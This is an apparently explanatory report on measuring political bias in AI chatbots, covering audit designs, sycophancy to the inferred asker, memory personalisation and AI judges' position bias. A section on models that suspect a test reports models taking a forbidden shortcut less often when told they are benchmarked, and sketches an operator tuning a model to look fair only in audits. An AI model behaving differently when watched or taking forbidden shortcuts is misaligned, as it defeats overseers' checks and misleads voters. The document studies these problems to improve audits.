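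*Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that found a moderate hostile media effect, which was stronger among people who care more about the issue. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments, with about 800 people each, in which partisans saw neutral news as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side.

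The people most likely to complain about the campaign site are therefore the ones most likely to see bias in fair verdicts. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the site favours Adams. A typical supporter of Baker has a 60% chance of calling it pro-Adams if it is, and a 45% chance if it's fair. One such complaint should raise the investigator's estimate only to 25%:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 0.25

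A supporter of Adams is much less likely to say that the site favours Adams. If the chance of saying so is 15% when the site does favour Adams and 3% when it's fair, the same calculation gives 56%. (These numbers are invented, but the direction should hold.) So the reports of a left slant from Democrats are better evidence than those from Republicans. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a site is fair, since some partisans on the favoured side will always want more.

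Balanced AI answers seem to provoke less hostility than this research would suggest. Stray and colleagues also tested answers with one paragraph for each side, and conservatives gave these an average approval of 0.68 and liberals 0.69. Answers that took a person's own side scored only slightly higher, at about 0.75. Participants didn't know which model they were judging, which may have reduced their hostility. Some of the effect remained, though. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side, and one critic of school vouchers objected that there were "not two sides of this coin".

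Users' praise is also unreliable evidence of impartiality. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair" when the models were only echoing their views. If the campaign site agreed with all its visitors, they might praise it highly for being impartial.

### Do labels and warnings help?

The evidence that an "AI" label raises trust is thin and mostly indirect. In the first four studies in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from an AI than from a human. But those decisions were about the participants themselves, which is different from reading a verdict on a politician. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites 2025 research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading, and so resisted opposing views less.

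None of these experiments labeled some answers "neutral" or "fact-check" and left others unlabeled, so they don't measure how much the campaign site's "nonpartisan" banner adds to its influence.

General warnings have done little to reduce the influence of slanted answers. In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". More people noticed the promotion, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, wasn't statistically significant. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete research, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task and "nothing helped".

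A warning that names a political opponent can have a much larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the other party. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

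Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The stronger warning also lowered the share of people who abandoned the belief altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%, and people who saw it wrote more and argued more. A milder notice, which mentioned bias without saying whom it favoured, reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning.

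In this case the warning made people worse informed by economists' standards, because the chatbot was arguing for the expert view. Adams's campaign could use the same method against an honest fact-checker by telling supporters that it belongs to Baker. A useful warning would make people discount slanted answers more than fair ones, so researchers would have to test it on both. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested their warnings only on a chatbot instructed to be truthful, and Salvi and colleagues only on one instructed to sell.

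## What have political audits of chatbots found?

Users' impressions of a chatbot's politics are unreliable, so researchers, journalists and developers have run systematic audits. The results often seem to contradict each other. In the summer of 2026, one audit found that an OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while another found an OpenAI model the most balanced of six. Much of the disagreement comes from how the auditors posed their questions.

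### Five ways to audit a chatbot

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Gives the model a quiz that places people on a political scale | How the model behaves when users want help and not an opinion |
| Paired-prompt test | Makes the same request for two opposed positions and compares the answers | A preference that appears only when the model has to choose |
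| Realistic conversation | Sends the kind of question users ask and grades each answer | Unequal treatment that shows only when two answers are side by side |
| Writing task | Asks for essays, speeches or posts and classifies the stance of each | Errors and selective evidence within a text |
| Predicted votes | Has the model vote on real parliamentary motions and compares it with the parties | The model's reasons, and whether it would help both sides |

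Most early audits used questionnaires. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) note that these questionnaires usually contain only 20 to 65 statements, chosen by experts, and that rewording a statement can change a model's answer. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that all except Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

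Political quizzes are easy to run and put models on the same scale as people. But Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) point out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that voters mostly ask chatbots to do tasks, such as drafting a post, and rarely to fill in a quiz. A model that looks neutral on a left–right scale may still write pro-environmental text about climate and tough-on-crime text about gangs.

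### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic, Claude's developer, has published a paired-prompt test that anyone can run. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, covering nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. In one pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, the first request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the second is to argue that it weakens healthcare. The model answers each request in a separate conversation. An AI grader then reads both answers and scores them in three ways.

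The even-handedness score depends on whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would score badly if one answer defended the law in three detailed paragraphs and the other attacked it in a few bullet points. The opposing-perspectives score records whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "however". The third score counts refusals.

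If a model writes two forceful essays about the law that are equally long and equally well supported but concede nothing, the pair does well on even-handedness and badly on opposing perspectives. This is how Claude Sonnet 4.5 could score 94% on the first measure and only 35% on the second.

In Anthropic's 2025 results, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. However, Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that a system prompt can change the score noticeably.

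Those models are now out of date. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. In October the company reported 99% for Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial in The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

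A high score doesn't show whether the failures favor one side. At 98.3%, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed. If the conservative answer was weaker in 12 of them and the liberal answer in 11, the failures are probably noise. If the conservative answer was weaker in all 23, the model has a small tilt but the same score. A disguised advocate could also slant its answers on only a few subjects. A model that was impartial on abortion and gun control but slanted every answer about Adams's tariff plan would lose hardly any points on a test with 150 topics.

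### OpenAI's five axes of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the Mexican border, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes the country as "being invaded". The neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

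A grader model then looks for five kinds of bias. The examples here are invented:

- **User invalidation** dismisses the user's viewpoint. The answer might put "invaded" in scare quotes.
- **User escalation** amplifies the user's stance, for instance by adding fresh outrage about racism at the border.
- **Personal political expression** presents an opinion as the model's own ("I think the border should be more open").
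- **Asymmetric coverage** gives one side of a question that has several legitimate sides, when the user didn't ask for one side.
- **Political refusal** declines a political question without a good reason.

The overall bias score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. These results date from October 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

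OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but most questions people ask ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers. The test also excluded answers that depend on web search, so it could not have detected the citations of partisan news sites that NewsGuard found in chatbots' answers.

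### The Washington Post's short answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and classified the arguments in their answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
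| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Claude and Gemini gave both sides in all their other answers. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. The percentages are consistent with a list of about 30 questions. If so, a single answer would move a model's score by about three points.

According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post limited answers to 30 words. This left little room for a second side and made the test more like a questionnaire than a normal conversation. Still, Gemini included both sides 93% of the time, so the limit can't fully explain GPT-5.5's 80%.

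The Post counts an answer as balanced if it gives both sides, whatever the question. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, and people may reasonably disagree about whether an impartial evaluator should offer one. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

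The audit also shows why we can't infer a developer's intentions from a chatbot's score. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "conservative principles", yet in this audit Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave a purely right-leaning answer on transgender rights that matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is possible, but one answer is weak evidence, and ordinary training examples could also have produced it.

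### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

Bruinsma and colleagues, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, studied six models before Sweden's election of September 13, 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular online voter guides and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions, and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each combination. This produced 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total, of which 146,350 yielded usable text.

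Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into "only pro" (+2), "mostly pro" (+1), neutral (0), "mostly con" (−1) and "only con" (−2), with refusals counted separately. The average is the model's position on an issue. When the neutral prompts asked Grok 4.3 about introducing a third legal gender, it wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con:

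(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83.

All six models argued either side on request. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, 83% to 93% of each model's texts supported it, and when the prompt called it a bad idea, at least 97% opposed it. The models differed on neutral prompts. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok did so on only 9. On 50 issues, most of Grok's texts gave only the case in favour.

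No model argued mostly against any proposal in response to the neutral prompts, which may be partly due to their wording. The paper's example of a neutral prompt requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already a request for one side. The wording can't easily explain Grok's answers on gender, though. Grok argued against adding a legal gender and strongly supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+1.92, against an average of +0.79 for the others), so it took the conservative side whether that meant supporting or opposing the proposal. Grok also favoured making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models were neutral on average (−0.03).

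The researchers then calculated how far each model was, on average, from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The voter guides had placed the parties at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each of the 97 proposals. Here are three of the models and four of the parties, from left to right:

| | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
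| OpenAI's model | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The distances are also hard to interpret for a cautious model. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, which is 1 point from a party that mildly agrees or disagrees and 2 points from a party with a strong view. It would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest opinions, even though it had never taken a side. This probably affects OpenAI's model most. The classifications also need checking, because the team had set aside 540 texts for two people to code by hand but hadn't finished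 that work when the paper appeared.

### Votes in three parliaments

Chen and colleagues replaced the experts' statements with 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and told the models to answer only "for" or "against" (or "abstain" for the Spanish motions). They could then compare a model's votes with the parties' votes.

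In all three countries, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like right-wing conservative and far-right parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. The researchers also used experts' ratings of the parties to convert votes into positions on an economic and a social scale, where the models appeared more moderate. In the Netherlands, the models scored as centre-left on economics but were much closer to the middle on social questions than the progressive parties were.

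How often a model agrees with a party can be a misleading measure of its political leaning, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever the motions are about.

A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers changed only the party named as a motion's proposer and measured how the model's support changed. If a model backs 60 of 100 motions when the prompt names no party, and 52 of the same motions when it names Vox, the model's score for Vox is −8. In most models, right-wing and far-right parties had the clearest negative scores. GPT-4o mini's scores for these parties were negative in all three countries. One of the exceptions was a small Mistral model, which had negative scores for nearly every Norwegian party.

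This swap test gives better evidence of a tilt than the voting record does. A model might vote with the left because the left's motions are more convincing, but in this test the motion stayed the same. The study used old and mostly small models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so we can't infer from its results how current chatbots behave.

### Why the results conflict

The audits seem to disagree most about OpenAI, whose model was the most one-sided in the Post's audit and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The two teams may have tested different versions. Even if they tested the same one, the Post allowed only 30 words, while the Swedish team allowed several hundred and asked for essays and speeches, which leave room for caveats. The same model could easily give blunt answers under the Post's limit and more careful ones in the Swedish test.

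A model can also argue both sides equally well and still favor one when it has to choose. Suppose the campaign site's model writes equally good speeches for Adams's tariff plan and Baker's, but names Adams's every time an auditor asks which plan is better. It would pass a paired-prompt test on tariffs and look thoroughly partisan on a questionnaire. Both results would be correct, but equal help is a poor standard for verdicts on facts, so a 99% score for even-handedness is weak reassurance about a fact-checker. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish audit of several leading chatbots from February and March 2026, which recommends against using chatbots for political advice.

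Some audits seem to conflict because they compare a model with different things. The Post and the Swedish team of Bruinsma and colleagues both tested Grok 4.3. The Post found that it leaned left more often than right, while the Swedish team found it more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. These findings are compatible, and the Post also found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

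A third audit is harder to reconcile with the Post's. In May 2026 Forum AI published a study of four chatbots' answers to more than 3,100 news questions. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. The study used different questions from the Post's audit and possibly a different version of Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed, but that figure combines failures of accuracy, bias and sourcing, so it doesn't measure political tilt. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

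The political centre also differs between countries. The Post's audit counted GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare, in which the government pays for everyone's care, as left-leaning. In Sweden, where taxes already fund most healthcare, the same opinion would hardly distinguish one party from another. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, whereas in Sweden the nearest party was the country's largest, which is left of centre on economics but has moved right on crime and defence. A model could give identical answers in both countries and be on the left in one but near the middle in the other, so calling it "left-leaning" means little unless the auditor names the country and the issues.

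Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased because the facts on a contested issue supported one side.

### Can developers grade themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided what counts as bias, trained their models to avoid it, wrote the test and used their own model as the grader. OpenAI's reference answers follow its own published rules for ChatGPT, so a good score partly shows that ChatGPT follows those rules. If a company doesn't recognise a bias, its model would probably have that bias, and its test and grader would probably miss it.

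Anthropic tried to address this by having a competitor's model regrade some of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness 92% of the time, and another Claude model agreed with them 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

The 92% agreement between GPT-5 and Claude is high partly because most pairs pass. The six models' scores averaged about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). GPT-5 and Claude did clearly better than that, but they still disagreed about many of the pairs that matter, which are those that at least one of them thought uneven.

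An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed. GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, and the two differed most on Llama 4, the model with the worst score. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In others, both answers helped, but one made its case noticeably more clearly and persuasively.

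Claude's stricter reading seems better, because a disguised advocate could write a strong essay for Adams and a polite, empty one for Baker, and a grader as lenient as GPT-5 might pass the pair. But the disagreement means that Llama 4's 66% depends partly on which model graded it.

The check offers some evidence against crude favouritism. So does the fact that Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than it scored other Claude models. But the check can't rule out a bias that both graders share. If Claude and GPT-5 both slightly underrated how convincing conservative essays are, their scores would agree and both be wrong.

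The site The Stochastic Parrot reran the test with 36 pairs of its own and a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results are consistent with Anthropic's claims, but the sample is too small to confirm them, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%. The site found stronger signs of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

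*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used more safeguards. It gave seven open models legal questions about an invented conflict, swapped the aggressor and the victim (Russia attacks Ukraine, Ukraine attacks Russia), and compared 5,600 pairs of answers. Claude was the judge, but none of the seven models was Anthropic's. A second judge from another developer rescored every pair, both judges rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people graded 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

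They also measured how uneven a model's answers are when politics isn't involved, which Anthropic's headline score doesn't show. Some pairs used fictional countries or real ones with no recent conflict between them, such as France and Germany. On a scale from 0 to 15, where 0 means equal treatment, every model treated countries in real conflict or tension less evenly than these controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Rewording the opening sentence also produced substantial differences between answers, so an auditor who skipped the controls would have mistaken some ordinary inconsistency for political bias.

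## How much does an audit result depend on who seems to be asking?

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to the interviewer. Language models do something similar, and a questionnaire without context leaves a model to infer who sent it. Some of the left lean that auditors repeatedly find could therefore come from what the model infers about the auditor.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this idea on six models from five developers. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. They first presented every item with no introduction. Then they presented 587 of the items, including the 500 survey questions that most divide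 the parties, under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about themselves. One introduction was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

For the survey questions, they measured how far each of the model's answers was, on average, from the answers given by each party's supporters. Suppose the options are "strongly favour", "favour", "oppose" and "strongly oppose", each one step apart. If 60% of Democrats strongly favour a law and 40% favour it, while 30% of Republicans oppose it and 70% strongly oppose it, then a model that answers "favour" is on average 0.6 steps from the Democrats and 1.7 steps from the Republicans (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2). Its answer therefore counts as closer to the Democrats.

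| Who is asking | Questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left by default on all three questionnaires. With the conservative introduction, the share of questions on which they were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, ending at 14–15%. On the Political Compass, five models crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved only about halfway to the centre.

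### Are the models fitting their answers to the asker?

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the models moved eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. Much of this gap probably reflects the models' starting point, which left less room to move toward the progressive. A model in the middle of each range would be at 74% by default, 89% for the progressive and 29% for the conservative. It would have moved 15 of the 26 points available for the progressive and 45 of the 74 available for the conservative, about 60% of the way in both cases.

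Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the asymmetry as accommodation. They think the models already assume that the asker wants a left-leaning answer, so learning that the asker is progressive changes little. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model, before answering, guess which option the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models guessed the Democratic-preferred option 75% of the time and the Republican-preferred option 11% of the time. They guessed the Democratic-preferred option 87% of the time with a progressive asker and 19% with a conservative one.

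In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the default asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that people often portray academics as left-leaning.

But the models also placed this asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were tailoring their answers to please a progressive. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct may simply assume that the asker wants the correct answer. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves caution that a model's account of its reasoning may not match what drives its answers.

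The main rival explanation is that the models took "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). They argue that a model with firm political commitments should resist such a shift. This is weak evidence against the rival explanation, since there were only six models and a model that starts further left has further to move even if it is just playing a role.

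A better reply is that the models still shifted to the right, though by less, when one of Törnberg and Schimmel's milder introductions described the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That introduction doesn't invite role-play, so accommodation seems to be part of the effect. They accept that following instructions almost certainly contributes too.

### The default lean is still there

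Törnberg and Schimmel also tried introductions from "an ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retired person. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changed the models' average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Someone who reveals nothing about their politics would probably get much the same left-leaning answers as an auditor, so the experiment doesn't show that the left lean appears only in audits.

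The Political Compass may understate the left-wing lean. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing answer, so a model that tends to agree with everything would score to the right.

The results may not fully apply to current chatbots. Törnberg and Schimmel ran the tests in April 2026 on models that developers have since replaced. They used no system prompt and mostly multiple-choice answers.

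Users can also reveal their politics by arguing for something, without naming a party. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of cue in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models comment on invented news events, such as new air-quality rules that brought investment in renewable energy but raised manufacturers' costs. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included a first-person opinion, and some did both.

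Some models were swayed more by the asker's identity and others by the asker's stated opinion, and a model's response to one didn't reliably predict its response to the other. An auditor who varies only the asker's party could therefore pass a model that readily gives in to a stated opinion. Identity and opinion together generally moved a model by less than the sum of their separate effects.

### What ChatGPT told 160 voters

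In these experiments the researchers stated the user's politics outright. A commercial chatbot can pick up hints about a user's politics from months of earlier conversations, which an auditor who queries the model through a programming interface never sees. A Princeton team tested the effect of this memory in real accounts just before the 2026 midterms (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

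Between October 31 and November 3, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions made it possible to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

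With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is a small effect. The difference between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale.

Some individual answers changed much more. For one Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was the protection of democracy, the judges scored the answer without memory as neutral (0) but gave the one that used memory −3, the most pro-Democratic score possible. In the second answer, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only 2 such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

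The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasised, since the team found no substantial differences in sources or tone. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) quotes the team's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The team warns that these preliminary results may change as it refines its data and methods. The study may also miss some personalisation, because chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But it is better evidence of what voters actually read than a questionnaire is.

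### Language, wording and the order of the options

An auditor can also change a model's score without mentioning the user. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details.

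Changing the language often moved a model by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. That is too small to move a model from socialist to free-market views, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. The models didn't seem to have a separate political outlook in each of the 14 languages. When Debevc and colleagues told them to play different political characters, the characters usually kept the same relative positions across languages.

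The order of the options can skew the result more. A model that always chose the first option would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social scale. To address this, Debevc and colleagues reversed the options, the answer labels, and then both together, and averaged the results.

With this averaging, however, a model that ignores the statements altogether scores zero and looks like a perfect centrist. The smallest Gemma model did almost exactly this. Its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma. A score near the centre can therefore mean either that a model is moderate or that it can't do the test.

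Telling the largest Gemma model to be a centrist mostly changed how strongly it answered. The share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from around 60% to between 21% and 26%. But the share of left-leaning economic answers fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of libertarian social answers hardly changed. This result would suit an operator who wanted to fake neutrality, because the answers sound milder but lean much the same way.

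### When a model suspects a test

Models that can tell a questionnaire probably comes from a researcher may also behave differently because of it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, draws on pre-release tests of new models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

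A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that used tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

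A small experiment suggests that who seems to be asking can have a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

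None of these tests concerned politics. The closest political evidence comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, who introduced the user as a university researcher. This made almost no difference, but that may be because the models had already guessed they were talking to one. The worry is greatest for a disguised advocate, because the operator of the campaign site could tell its model to be fair whenever a question looks like part of an audit and to judge Adams leniently when a voter asks casually. The site would then look fair in an audit of a thousand multiple-choice questions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could appear benign during them and act differently once in use.

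More natural questions make a test harder for a model to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that imitates real use. For a political audit, the simplest version is to send the model questions that voters have asked, in their own words and from ordinary accounts, and compare the answers with those from the formal test.

### What an auditor has to vary

Sycophancy and disguised advocacy can look identical when only one kind of person asks, but a site built to help Adams should favour Adams even when Baker's supporters ask. Suppose an auditor submits equally accurate claims from both candidates to two sites, and records how many percentage points more often each site rates Adams's claims "true":

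| Who is asking | Site that echoes its users | Site built to favour Adams |
|---|---|---|
| Adams supporter | +20 | +24 |
| Nobody in particular | +12 | +22 |
| Baker supporter | −18 | +19 |

An auditor who used only the middle row would conclude that both sites favour Adams. Averaging the two partisan rows gives +1 for the site that echoes its users and +21.5 for the other. For a model in the middle of Törnberg and Schimmel's ranges, the same calculation puts it closer to Democrats on 59% of questions, well below the default 74% but still more than half. The average is only a rough guide because it assumes the two introductions are equally strong cues, so an auditor should publish the separate results as well.

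Before attributing a lean to a model, an auditor should vary the asker's stated identity and stated opinions separately, and compare accounts with and without a history. The auditor should also vary the language, the wording of the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options, and include some questions that don't look like a test. If the lean keeps its direction across these changes, the auditor can reasonably attribute it to the system. If it appears only in English, or only when the asker seems to be an academic, the finding applies only to those conditions.

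Auditors can't test every combination of factors. Debevc and colleagues' study had 134,400 possible set-ups for a model playing a political character, so they used a sample of 300 in which each language appeared about equally often, as did each format. This was enough to estimate the average effect of each factor, but not how all the factors interact.

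## Do AI judges disclose what sways their verdicts?

Many political audits use AI judges to grade answers, and Anthropic checked its own judge only against other models, including GPT-5. A judge usually gives a reason with its verdict, and the campaign site would print that reason under each rating. If these reasons reliably named whatever swayed the verdict, readers could spot bias by reading them. Researchers can test whether they do by changing an irrelevant detail, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the judge's reason mentions that detail.

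### Position, length and self-preference

A judge writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The verdict is a number if the judge is scoring a single answer, or the letter A or B if it is choosing between two.

Position bias means the verdict depends on the order of the answers. Suppose a campaign site asks a judge which of two candidates' housing statements is clearer. The judge picks Adams's statement when it comes first, but picks Baker's when that one comes first. The bias does little harm if the site alternates the order. But if the site lists the candidates alphabetically, Adams benefits every time, even though nobody planned it.

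AI judges differ widely in how much the order of the answers sways them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from 50% in 21 judges, and found gaps from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Some judges prefer the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever answer came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found significant position bias in eight models that judged legal disputes, where the order determines which party the judge reads first.

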